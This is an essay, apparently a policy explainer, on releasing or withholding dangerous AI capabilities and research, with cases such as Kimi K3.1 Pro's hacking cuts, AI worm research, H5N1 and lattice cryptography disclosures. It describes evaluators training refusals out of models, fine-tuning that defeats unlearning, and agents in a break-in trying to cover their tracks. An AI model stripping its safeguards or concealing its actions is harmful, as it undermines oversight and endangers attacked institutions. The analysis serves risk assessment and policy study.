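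1. **Measure C.** In ordinary tests, Heron refuses most requests for exploits and completes 5 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. Evaluators then do what an attacker would do and train the refusals away. Heron now completes 60 per cent. The framework uses the higher figure, because it judges open weights by what a well-resourced user could extract from them.
2. **Compare it with a baseline.** The best existing open model completes 40 per cent after the same treatment, so Heron adds 20 percentage points.
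3. **Assess T.** One server is enough to run Heron, so skilled individuals can modify it and pass the stripped version on to people with no such skill.
4. **Assess E.** Once the weights are public, people can run Heron in any country, and the developer can't see what they are doing.
5. **Assess R.** In country A, hospitals install urgent software fixes within a week and have practised working without computers. In country B, fixes take months and no one has tested the backups.
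6. **Choose a zone.** Evaluators might place Heron in the yellow zone for country A and in the red zone for country B.

In the yellow zone, the developer could offer Heron as a hosted model to vetted security teams for three months. If hospitals used that time to repair the flaws Heron found, R would rise, and a second assessment might permit full release.

Tse and colleagues base their threshold on the resilience of "the receiving society", but downloadable weights reach both countries in the example on the same day. They don't settle which country should count. If the threshold is based on the less resilient country, few powerful models will ever qualify for release. If the developer considers only its own country, people elsewhere bear a risk they had no say in.

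A rival might also publish an equally capable open model during the three months. Heron's marginal risk would then fall to almost nothing, and its developer would have little reason to withhold it, even though hospitals in country B would be in more danger than when the assessment began. Evaluators can use the framework to judge one developer's release, but not to stop other developers from releasing their models.

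Tse and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are more uncertain for open models than for hosted ones, because safeguards may not survive further training. In research they cite, training on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

### What Moonshot removed

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a case of partial withholding. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explains how Moonshot measured the effect of its cuts to the training material. Its test used recently disclosed vulnerabilities in programs such as the Linux kernel, with protections against exploits switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

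Moonshot found that the model became steadily better at hacking as the later stages of training grew. It traced the improvement to security material and exercises, which it then removed. Comparisons of a model with and without such cuts are unusual. The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5 per cent of tasks to 19 per cent, but hacking performance had risen by about 57 percentage points since Kimi K3, so they reversed only about a sixth of that gain.

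The company defended the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that hacking capability should spread gradually. This argument about marginal risk is reasonable as long as the closed models really are substitutes for K3.1 Pro.

Later tests suggest that the model was still formidable after the cuts. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed similarly on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June under restricted access. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi completed the full attack on one small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. The number of attempts was small, and no human defenders were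 active on the networks. But Kimi refused none of the tasks, so the testers had no safeguards to remove. For attackers to whom Anthropic would never give access to Mythos 5, the open model added much to what was already available.

Moonshot could have removed more, or kept the model hosted instead of releasing its weights. More precise removal may become possible, but researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities. Tse and colleagues describe placing selected abilities in separate modules that a developer could leave out of the public release, but researchers have so far shown this only at small scale.

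### What the worm researchers kept back

Researchers can withhold more selectively when they publish a paper, because a paper can show that something is possible without giving readers the means to do it. In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, about malicious programs that use AI to spread from one computer to another. They thought the public needed evidence of the threat, but their method could also help someone build such a program.

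Before publishing, the researchers sought advice from several offices at their university and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. These conversations influenced how they contained the experiments, what they published, and who could see the rest. They put their account of the dual-use risks before the introduction.

The researchers published the general argument and the main results but withheld parts of the method and the software they had built around the model. When deciding whether to remove a detail, they considered how much its absence would hinder other researchers from understanding the threat. They had also limited the danger during the research by choosing not to make improvements that would mainly have helped the program hide.

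The authors promised to publish their test environment and containment practices so that others could study defences safely. The university was setting up a process for vetted researchers to apply for access to the program itself. Until that process is running, outsiders can assess the argument but can't repeat the experiment exactly. In Bostrom's terms, the authors withheld hazardous data but released a hazardous idea. They released the idea because defenders needed to know about the threat to prepare for it.

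### Who decides, who checks and who else complies

A company that withholds a model and sells access to it profits from withholding, so critics doubt that it can judge its own releases fairly. Advocates of withholding can reply that companies that publish their models have conflicts of interest too. Özcan and colleagues note that a developer may give a model away to make a rival's product less valuable or to increase demand for its other services.

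An outside decision-maker would help with both. Özcan and colleagues suggest placing expert panels within AI safety institutes, modeled on the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly reviews advances in chemistry that could affect the Chemical Weapons Convention. For now, companies mostly decide for themselves. When OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in July 2025, citing safety, it relied on its own framework, and no outside body oversaw the decision. Critics who fear concentrated power could also object that a single official gatekeeper would have even more power.

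Secrecy also makes claims hard to check. A lab could exaggerate a danger to attract attention or encourage rules that hurt its competitors. Controlled review partly addresses this problem. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI tests, withholds the exact prompts it uses to get around models' safeguards, because attackers could reuse them. But it retains the underlying evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, as Maple, Yucel and colleagues explain in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026).

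The credibility of such a review depends on who chooses the auditors, and no one has comparably checked Moonshot's figures. Anyone can test the published version of K3.1 Pro, but the company has kept its test and the uncut version that scored 90.5 per cent private, so outsiders can't confirm how much the removal achieved.

The hardest objection for advocates of withholding is that when one lab holds back its work, other labs can still publish theirs. In 2025, Anthropic added extra protections to Claude Opus 4 because of the risk that it could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's open R1 model, updated the same month, scored higher on a general capability index. The index doesn't measure how much a model helps with weapons, so R1 may not have been equally dangerous. Even so, DeepSeek could publish it without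 meeting Anthropic's standard.

In the five-lab example, one lab's promise never to release the tool reduces the chance that any lab releases it only from 41 per cent to about 34 per cent. A shared rule to follow the majority would reduce it to below 1 per cent. Advocates can add that "someone else will publish it anyway" becomes true if every lab reasons that way. Where a real substitute already exists, though, publishing is the better choice under the selective position, because withholding would lose the benefits and prevent little harm.

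A shared rule would need agreement across companies and countries, and there is little sign of that agreement. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public but did not address the particular risks of the most advanced models. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that no one had yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

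## The case for accepting that capabilities spread and preparing for it

Some researchers think a developer's decision about release mostly affects when a dangerous capability spreads, whereas supporters of openness and advocates of withholding both treat that decision as determining the outcome. If one lab withholds the capability, another will probably reproduce it, and before long people will run it on their own hardware. These researchers therefore think the most important decisions are those that hospitals, software companies and governments make before then.

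### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner rejected the conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep dangerous AI models from spreading. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had argued for doing this by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building in safeguards. Toner accepted most of the case for restricting such models, agreeing that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, and that society can't yet reliably stop them.

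Toner objects that matching any fixed level of performance quickly gets cheaper, even though training the best model of the day gets more expensive over time. Suppose that a model able to help a novice hack a power grid costs $100 million to train, and that the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year (both figures are invented). Matching it would cost about $400,000 after five years and about $15,000 after eight. A government can follow the most advanced developers by watching a few enormous computing clusters, but to keep this hacking ability from criminals it would have to watch more people and machines every year. Toner compares the problem to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under scrutiny for the traces in the soil.

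She therefore proposes treating the lag between leading models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Her suggestions include helping infrastructure operators rework their security, planning for recovery from major cyberattacks, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Many of these measures don't require AI. She offers them only as a sketch, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

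Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by using limited restrictions to delay wide availability, which Toner supports, and by using good forecasts to start preparing sooner. If forecasters warn in January of a capability that a leading model acquires in June and an open model matches in October, defenders who trust the forecast have nine months to prepare instead of four.

Forecasters have had some success with general trends. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites a prediction from early 2025 that the best score on a difficult software engineering test would reach 87 per cent in early 2026. The leading models scored around 80 per cent at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos later scored 93. But a hospital can't use a forecast of this kind to decide which of its machines to replace first.

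### Why Kapoor expects capabilities to spread

A buffer is useful only if the capability will spread. In June 2026 the AI researcher Sayash Kapoor gave five reasons to expect that it would, even under American restrictions. That month's export order against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had just shown how blunt those restrictions could be. The order covered foreign users even inside the United States, and Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

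Kapoor's first reason is that companies have weak defences against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' step-by-step reasoning to make copying harder, and Anthropic refuses Chinese customers, yet the gap between closed and open models had not grown when Kapoor wrote. Later estimates don't show that it has grown since. Mozilla put it at about four months in September, and Raschka (2026) put the best open model 93 days behind on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The two used different measures, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging every generation of models by a single set of benchmarks. A steady gap also doesn't prove that the defences are useless, because it might have narrowed without them.

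The second reason is that Chinese developers have made real advances of their own, which Kapoor thinks American observers discount too heavily. Cloutier and colleagues found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business. This is good evidence that the models work, but it doesn't show how much their developers relied on copying. Kapoor adds that blocking distillation might push Chinese labs to innovate. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* quotes the political scientist Jennifer Lind making the same argument about chip controls. Her example is DeepSeek's R1, which performed comparably to leading American models despite being trained on a fraction of the chips. R1 shows that a lab can do a lot with limited hardware, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek would have achieved less if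 it had had more chips.

Kapoor also thinks rivals catch up faster once they know something is possible. He compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister first did it in 1954. DeepSeek followed American companies into models that reason step by step, and Z.ai followed them into coding agents with GLM-5.2. The students who rebuilt GPT-2 in 2019 had the same advantage. Export controls can't take this knowledge back, and a developer could protect it only by keeping its achievements secret. However, a rival that knows where to spend money still has to raise it.

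His fourth reason is that people can improve a model's results without training a bigger one, by giving it better software tools, further training or more computing time for each task. Clark (2026) gives an example in *Import AI 468*. On a test of how well AI systems can improve a small open model, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 34.1 per cent by itself and 44.7 per cent inside Locus, a system built by Intology. Fable 5, a stronger model, scored 41.8 per cent without Locus.

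That is one test, and it doesn't involve hacking. Whoever has the stronger model can also add better tools to it, so the gap between the leaders and everyone else may not close. But a hospital's safety depends more on what its attackers can do than on the size of that gap. Better tools can make a downloaded model more dangerous long after its release, so a decision based on tests from the week of release may underestimate the eventual harm.

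Finally, Kapoor says there is no secret technique for training advanced AI. The main methods are well understood, and outsiders can work out a lab's plans from the jobs it advertises. This is the hardest of the five reasons to check, because companies don't publish everything they do. The best evidence for it is indirect. Companies keep catching up with their rivals within months, which probably wouldn't happen if one of them had a decisive secret.

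### Could stricter controls widen the gap?

Anthropic disagrees with this forecast. In a letter to US senators, it argued that better enforcement of export controls and action against distillation would prevent advanced capabilities from becoming broadly available. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called chips and the machines that make them "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI".

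Most of Kapoor's evidence comes from a period of leaky controls, so it can't rule out that stricter ones would work better. Toner's argument about cost implies that chip controls may limit who can build the huge clusters needed to train a leading model, but can't stop someone who needs only eight processors. Stricter controls could therefore delay the first open model with a given ability, but would do little once its weights were public.

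Even a long delay would probably end. Raschka's comparison put Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, 177 days behind the leaders. If every Chinese lab stopped publishing and no one else did better than Amazon, the lag would be about six months instead of three. The extra three months would help, because defenders could repair more systems, but they would still have to do the repairs.

Restricting models and preparing for their spread also compete for money and attention. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a focus on keeping models from bad actors could divert both from upgrading vulnerable systems. Restrictions also make ordinary users wait longer for useful models, as an article in Lawfare on managed access points out. If a government restricts a model but does not use the time to prepare, that wait achieves very little.

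### AI as a normal technology

Kapoor's forecast fits a broader view that he and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet. In their view, it may transform society, but only as fast as people and institutions change how they work, and people can remain in control of it.

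Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong where people use AI, because a request to a model often doesn't reveal whether it is harmful. An attacker who wants to steal an employee's password might ask a model to summarise public profiles and then write a friendly email. A salesperson might make the same two requests. Only the attacker's plan makes them dangerous, and the attacker may never reveal it to the model. Training the model to refuse to write persuasive emails would hinder the salesperson and do little to stop a determined attacker. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor still see some value in refusals, which slow down casual attackers.

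They oppose restrictions more strongly than Toner does. Like the companies that signed Microsoft's open letter, they object that relying on a few models creates single points of failure, and they compare the danger to that of the computer worms that exploited the world's reliance on Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If a restricted model's weights leak, a society that relied on restriction will have neglected its other defences.

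They recommend resilience instead. Some of their measures, such as early warning systems and legal protection for researchers, should help whatever AI turns out to be. They also favour open releases, but admit that these could make a future superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

Slow institutional change is also a problem for this programme, because defenders are institutions too. Narayanan and Kapoor note that factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. A hospital may be just as slow to adopt AI for its own defence, while a criminal gang has no regulator to satisfy. In *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, the security specialist Casey Ellis (2026) describes an airport computer that still runs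 Windows XP because other software depends on something older than the iPhone. He observes that the attacker's AI doesn't need a committee's approval. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agrees in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can, but it thinks they can still do a good deal with it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since become more worried about hacking. In 2025 they wrote that giving defenders powerful AI often tips the balance in their favour. By September 2026, they thought it plausible that more capable agents would upset that balance (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*). They were not certain, but saw enough evidence to call for urgent action. They single out hacking because agents can do it without human help, and they want similar investment in defences against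 other specific dangers, including biological ones.

They also admit that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They still expect dangers to become visible before becoming severe. They think the July break-in at Hugging Face fits this pattern, because the agents did little serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. One such episode is encouraging, but a more capable system might be better at hiding what it did.

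The case for preparation doesn't depend on AI being a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology* rejects the whole comparison with past technologies, but says Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy. It argues that if AI is unusually powerful, it is even more important not to slow down defenders.

### When preparation becomes an excuse

A developer could easily abuse this argument to justify publishing whatever it likes, by saying that the capability will spread anyway and that society will adapt. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) notes that developers might defend a model as safe on balance, even if people misuse it, because the model makes society more robust.

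Toner's reasoning doesn't support this. The buffer exists because developers keep their newest models private for a time and open equivalents arrive later. Whoever first publishes the weights of a model with a new capability ends the buffer for everyone, so a lab that believes in preparation has a reason not to be first. If several open models already offer the same capability, that reason mostly disappears.

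Tse and colleagues judge society's resilience as it stands at the time of release, so expected improvements should not count. They also say that open releases can strengthen resilience in ways that closed ones can't. A developer could use this second point to claim that its release will create the resilience that justifies it. Evaluators should ask for evidence from earlier releases before accepting such a claim.

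Vague predictions make the excuse easier. In the autumn of 2026, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He conceded that he should have specified what "fine" meant, and doubted it was the right word for a costly, forced change in how companies handle software. Because he hadn't stated a limit on the damage, almost any outcome short of collapse could have counted as fine.

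### Too little time and too little money

A few months may not be enough. AI currently speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them, according to the Lawfare article, and administrators must then install each fix without disrupting their users. Faster AI research would make this worse. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns of an "adaptation lag", in which safety measures fall behind rapidly changing capabilities. It adds that society's defences depend on how much time governments have between learning of a dangerous capability from a lab and malicious people gaining access to it. A lab that tells the government only on launch day shortens that time.

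Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, or that someone may suddenly find a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking. If several new threats arrived together within a few years, she would not be optimistic about society's chances. But she argues that trying to restrict access indefinitely would work even less well. Even partial preparation helps. An organisation can start requiring a second proof of identity at login within weeks, even if replacing its oldest machines takes years. Still, this argument supports preparation only as the best available policy, which may still fail.

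Governments may also promise preparation and never pay for it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes the present as a "defender's window" and urges governments and AI companies to invest in cybersecurity. It lists underfunded maintenance and recovery among the problems that have persisted for decades. OpenAI sells AI that defenders would use, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but the list is hard to dispute.

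Supporters of preparation can reply that much of this work is useful whether or not the forecasts about AI are right. Working backups, for example, help after an ordinary ransomware attack or a fire. But organisations neglected backups for decades despite this benefit, so the argument alone is unlikely to persuade them to spend more. Anyone who cites society's preparations as a reason to release a model should be able to point to money already spent and repairs already made.

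Some harms may have no adequate defence. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that the world has no plan for the worst misuse of open models, such as engineering a pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that information about biological weapons is already widely available, and that controls on dangerous materials and equipment will also work against attackers who use AI.

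Their answer is reasonable for a single attempt, but AI could also increase the number of attempts. Suppose that controls stop 99 per cent of attempts, each independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent with ten attempts and about 87 per cent with 200. To keep the risk at 10 per cent with 200 attempts, the controls would have to stop about 99.95 per cent of them. Controls that were adequate when few people had the expertise may therefore need to improve a great deal.

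Toner limits her argument to people misusing AI. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

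## Whether a published finding helps attackers or defenders more

Defenders can prepare only for dangers they know about, and they learn of many from published research, but attackers can read the same papers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then researchers at the University of Oxford, proposed a way to judge which side gains more from published knowledge, as distinct from finished tools such as model weights.

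Put as questions, the five factors in their framework are:

1. Would attackers get the knowledge anyway, without the publication?
2. Can attackers understand it and use it?
3. Can defenders absorb it and put people to work on a solution?
4. Does an adequate fix exist?
5. How quickly and cheaply does the fix reach everyone who is exposed?

The framework covers only misuse, so a finding that helps attackers slightly more than defenders may still be worth publishing for its value to medicine or mathematics.

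### Software flaws, bomb designs and bird flu

Publishing does little harm if attackers already have the knowledge or soon will. Estimates of how quickly outsiders find secret software flaws vary widely. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private stock of more than 200 exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of such flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records that same year and put the figure at 15 to 20 per cent. Both estimates predate AI systems that search for flaws, so the rate is probably higher now.

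Even nuclear weapon designs could be discovered independently. In the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a bomb using only public sources, and they produced a credible design. The uranium or plutonium would have been harder for them to produce. Governments guard those materials, which limits what anyone can do with a leaked design. In software, by contrast, one skilled person can write an exploit and thousands of others can copy it.

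Defenders' prospects differ just as much. A software company that learns of a flaw can assign engineers to it the same day, fix the code and send out the update over the internet at almost no cost, though some customers will install it late. Hardly anyone outside government could protect people better by studying a bomb design, and no one can change the physics that makes a bomb work. The framework therefore favours publishing most software flaws, usually after a delay for repairs, and keeping bomb designs secret.

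It is harder to tell whether influenza research helps attackers or defenders more. By 2011, the bird flu H5N1 had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year, two laboratories reported altered forms that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Few people had the training and facilities to repeat the work, though a single misuse could have been catastrophic. Vaccines and antiviral drugs offered a slow, partial fix. In the 2009 flu pandemic, most of the American vaccine arrived after infections had peaked.

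### The H5N1 dispute of 2011–2012

Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam had submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had submitted its paper to *Nature*. In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

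Supporters of full publication thought the details would help health workers recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and help vaccine makers prepare. Critics doubted that defenders could use the details quickly enough. Many countries collected few samples from birds and analysed them late, so a list of warning signs might go unused for months.

The board's compromise also required a way to get the missing details to scientists with a good reason to see them. No such system existed, and officials could not agree on who would choose the recipients or how to reconcile the arrangement with export law. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mainly flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Flu researchers had meanwhile begun a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, which eventually lasted about a year.

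In March, the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both appeared in full by June. The board said that the revised papers did not seem to enable immediate misuse, and that it had heard new evidence about their benefits. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to favour that result.

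The framework would not have settled this argument, because the experts disagreed about the answers to its questions. It does show what they needed to find out, above all whether surveillance teams could actually use the details. The affair also showed that redaction works poorly unless there is already a way to share the withheld details with defenders. The AI worm researchers had the same problem in 2026, when their paper came out while their university was still setting up access for vetted colleagues.

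### Why software habits do not carry over

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote partly because AI researchers had begun to borrow arguments for openness from computer security. They accepted that disclosing software flaws often favours defenders, but denied that anyone could assume the same of AI research. Many harmful uses of AI exploit people and institutions, which no one can patch the way they patch software. If a researcher publishes a better way to imitate voices, for example, a bank can stop identifying customers by voice, but no similar fix will protect every grandparent a fraudster might call.

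Some security flaws are expensive to fix. In 2003, the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths had long known of the weakness, so Blaze probably taught professional burglars little. But owners could remove the weakness only by replacing their locks, one building at a time.

Delaying publication also depends on there being a fix. In software, researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the vendor first and publish later. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu (2008) modelled this practice in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a public body sets a protected period before it publishes a flaw, and the vendor decides when to release a fix. Because the vendor doesn't bear all of its customers' losses, it typically releases the fix later than would be best for society. A deadline makes it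 release the fix sooner. Publishing immediately would expose users before any fix was ready, while a very long protected period would let the vendor take longer without always producing a better fix.

A simpler example, with invented figures, shows why the best delay usually lies between the extremes. Suppose publishing a flaw today would cause $100 million of damage, and each month of quiet repair before publication halves that amount. The chance that criminals have found the flaw independently rises by two percentage points a month, and if they have it, they do $50 million of damage a month. Over a delay of *T* months, the expected loss from secret discovery is then *T*²/2 million dollars (assuming, for simplicity, that repairs don't reduce it). The loss after publication is 100 × 2⁻ᵀ million dollars.

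| Delay before publication | Loss from secret discovery | Loss after publication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 months | $2 million | $25 million | $27 million |
| 4 months | $8 million | $6 million | $14 million |
| 6 months | $18 million | $2 million | $20 million |
| 12 months | $72 million | Almost nothing | $72 million |

The best delay is about four months, and it avoids 86 per cent of the loss. If repairs go slowly, so that the damage halves only once a year, the best delay is still between four and five months, but it avoids only about 13 per cent of the loss. If the people who must make the repairs can't start until someone tells them about the flaw, immediate publication is best.

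A company can quietly repair its own program, but changing an encryption method takes work by browser makers, banks, hospitals and everyone else who uses it. Researchers can partly get around this by publishing a warning and keeping the method of attack private. In late 2026, AI companies and governments published one set of cryptographic discoveries in full and only a warning about another.

### The lattice papers of 30 November

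Lattice cryptography protects secrets with a mathematical problem about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In one version, the attacker must recover the original numbers from a set of equations with small random errors added. Structured lattices have extra algebraic regularity, which makes encryption faster and keys shorter, but attackers might be able to exploit it. Two American standards designed to resist future quantum computers, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use structured lattices.

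Anthropic's main paper of 30 November described a faster quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the three companion papers strengthened confidence in a slower alternative that uses unstructured lattices. Anthropic also reported finding no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers.

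The attack is "quasi-polynomial", which describes how the work grows as the problem gets bigger. As a much simplified comparison, suppose breaking a system of size *n* used to take 2ⁿ steps and now takes *n* to the power of log₂ *n*. Increasing *n* from 256 to 1,024 would raise the old figure from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴, but the new one only from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰. A designer who relied on larger sizes for safety would gain far less security than expected.

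However, the standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding more components, as CIRG, the cryptographers' review group, explained. The actual attack also needs enormous computing resources that the simplified formula leaves out. Against the standards as people use them, it is much slower than the attacks cryptographers already knew, which are themselves hopelessly slow. The group expects a better version of the attack soon. It used AI models to improve the attack while estimating the resources required, and attackers could do the same.

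On 16 November, Anthropic shared its drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government. The cryptographers included several members of CIRG, a group of 21 that announced itself only on the final weekend before publication, while rumours were spreading that an AI lab had broken common encryption. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, noted that no public evidence had confirmed a practical break.

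In its initial assessment, the group recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption designed to resist quantum computers. It warned that people who postponed the move because of the new attack would stay longer on older systems that a quantum computer could break much more easily. It also encouraged combining schemes based on different mathematics and asked standards bodies to approve more alternatives. NIST, the US standards agency, had already chosen one backup, HQC, which doesn't use lattices.

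On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reached a similar view the day before, according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026). These judgements are credible because the papers are public and any cryptographer can check them for mistakes.

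### The discoveries that stayed secret

On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that it was unclear at first whether the warning concerned the lattice papers.

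Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's cyber agency, told journalists that the newly discovered encryption threat was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's publication. His agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. He expected the threat to remain a matter for national security and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

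In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both aim to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

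On Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, the two cases compare as follows:

| Factor | Lattice papers | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers learn it anyway? | Probably, as other labs' models improve. Favours publishing. | Probably, since two companies found weaknesses separately. Favours publishing. |
| Can attackers use it? | No, the cost is far beyond any computer. Favours publishing. | Officials suggest that only states could. Outsiders can't check. |
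| Can defenders absorb it? | Yes, cryptographers anywhere can study it. Favours publishing. | They can act on a warning, but need details to study the weakness. Favours publishing. |
| Does a fix exist? | Stronger settings and other designs. Favours publishing. | Post-quantum standards for new messages, but nothing for messages already copied. Mixed. |
| How fast does the fix reach people? | Slowly, but the danger is remote. Favours publishing. | Quickly for updated browsers, over years for other systems. Favours withholding the method. |

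By this measure, publishing the lattice papers was the right choice, because it gave cryptographers an early warning and some useful reassurance but gave attackers nothing they could use yet. The main harm was confusion among people who saw frightening headlines and had to work out that their bank was not affected.

The case for withholding the method is stronger for the other discoveries, because some vulnerable systems will remain in use for years. Britain's deadline for replacing its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. A US executive order gives agencies until 2035 to finish replacing theirs, with earlier deadlines for important systems. Even a perfect replacement would not protect messages that spies copied beforehand and stored in the hope of reading them later. But the long timetable is also a strong reason to publish the warning immediately, because most of the people who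 must act could not begin without it.

### What outsiders can and cannot judge

Outsiders have good reason to believe that the secret weaknesses exist. The companies that found them and officials in two governments have said so, and the companies are rushing to replace their own encryption, which would be an expensive thing to do if the weaknesses weren't real. Ordinary organisations also know roughly what to do, which is to install updates and move to the post-quantum standards.

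A hospital doesn't know what to replace first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's statement of 3 December names no algorithms and seems to address only Anthropic's published work. The public therefore can't judge from NIST's confidence how weak the older methods are. Breaking them might take ten thousand ordinary computers or a quantum computer that doesn't yet exist. The difference matters greatly to a hospital's budget, but nobody without access to the secret work can say which is needed.

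Experts have tried to work it out from the official advice. The NSA told operators to remove several methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but accepted larger versions of others as a stopgap. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from this that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common form of encryption, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. Bruce Schneier heard something similar from a source he considers reliable. The guess is plausible, but the order to remove these methods could also be routine, because the NSA's current rules already exclude them from those operators' networks and its guidance does not describe them as broken.

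Attackers can do this kind of detective work too, which is a weakness of publishing a warning without details. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. A foreign intelligence service can read the NSA's advice as closely as Valsorda did and point its own AI models at elliptic curves. Meanwhile, the small firms that most need plain instructions have to choose between rumours. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company the government had briefed, first told people to assume that two of the most widely used kinds of encryption were affected. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, notes that he then backed off and advised people to follow the NSA's guidelines. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply.

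Naming the affected methods would have reduced the confusion while keeping the attack private, but it would also have told attackers where to look. Whether naming them would have been worthwhile depends on how hard the attack is to find with that hint, and outsiders can't assess that.

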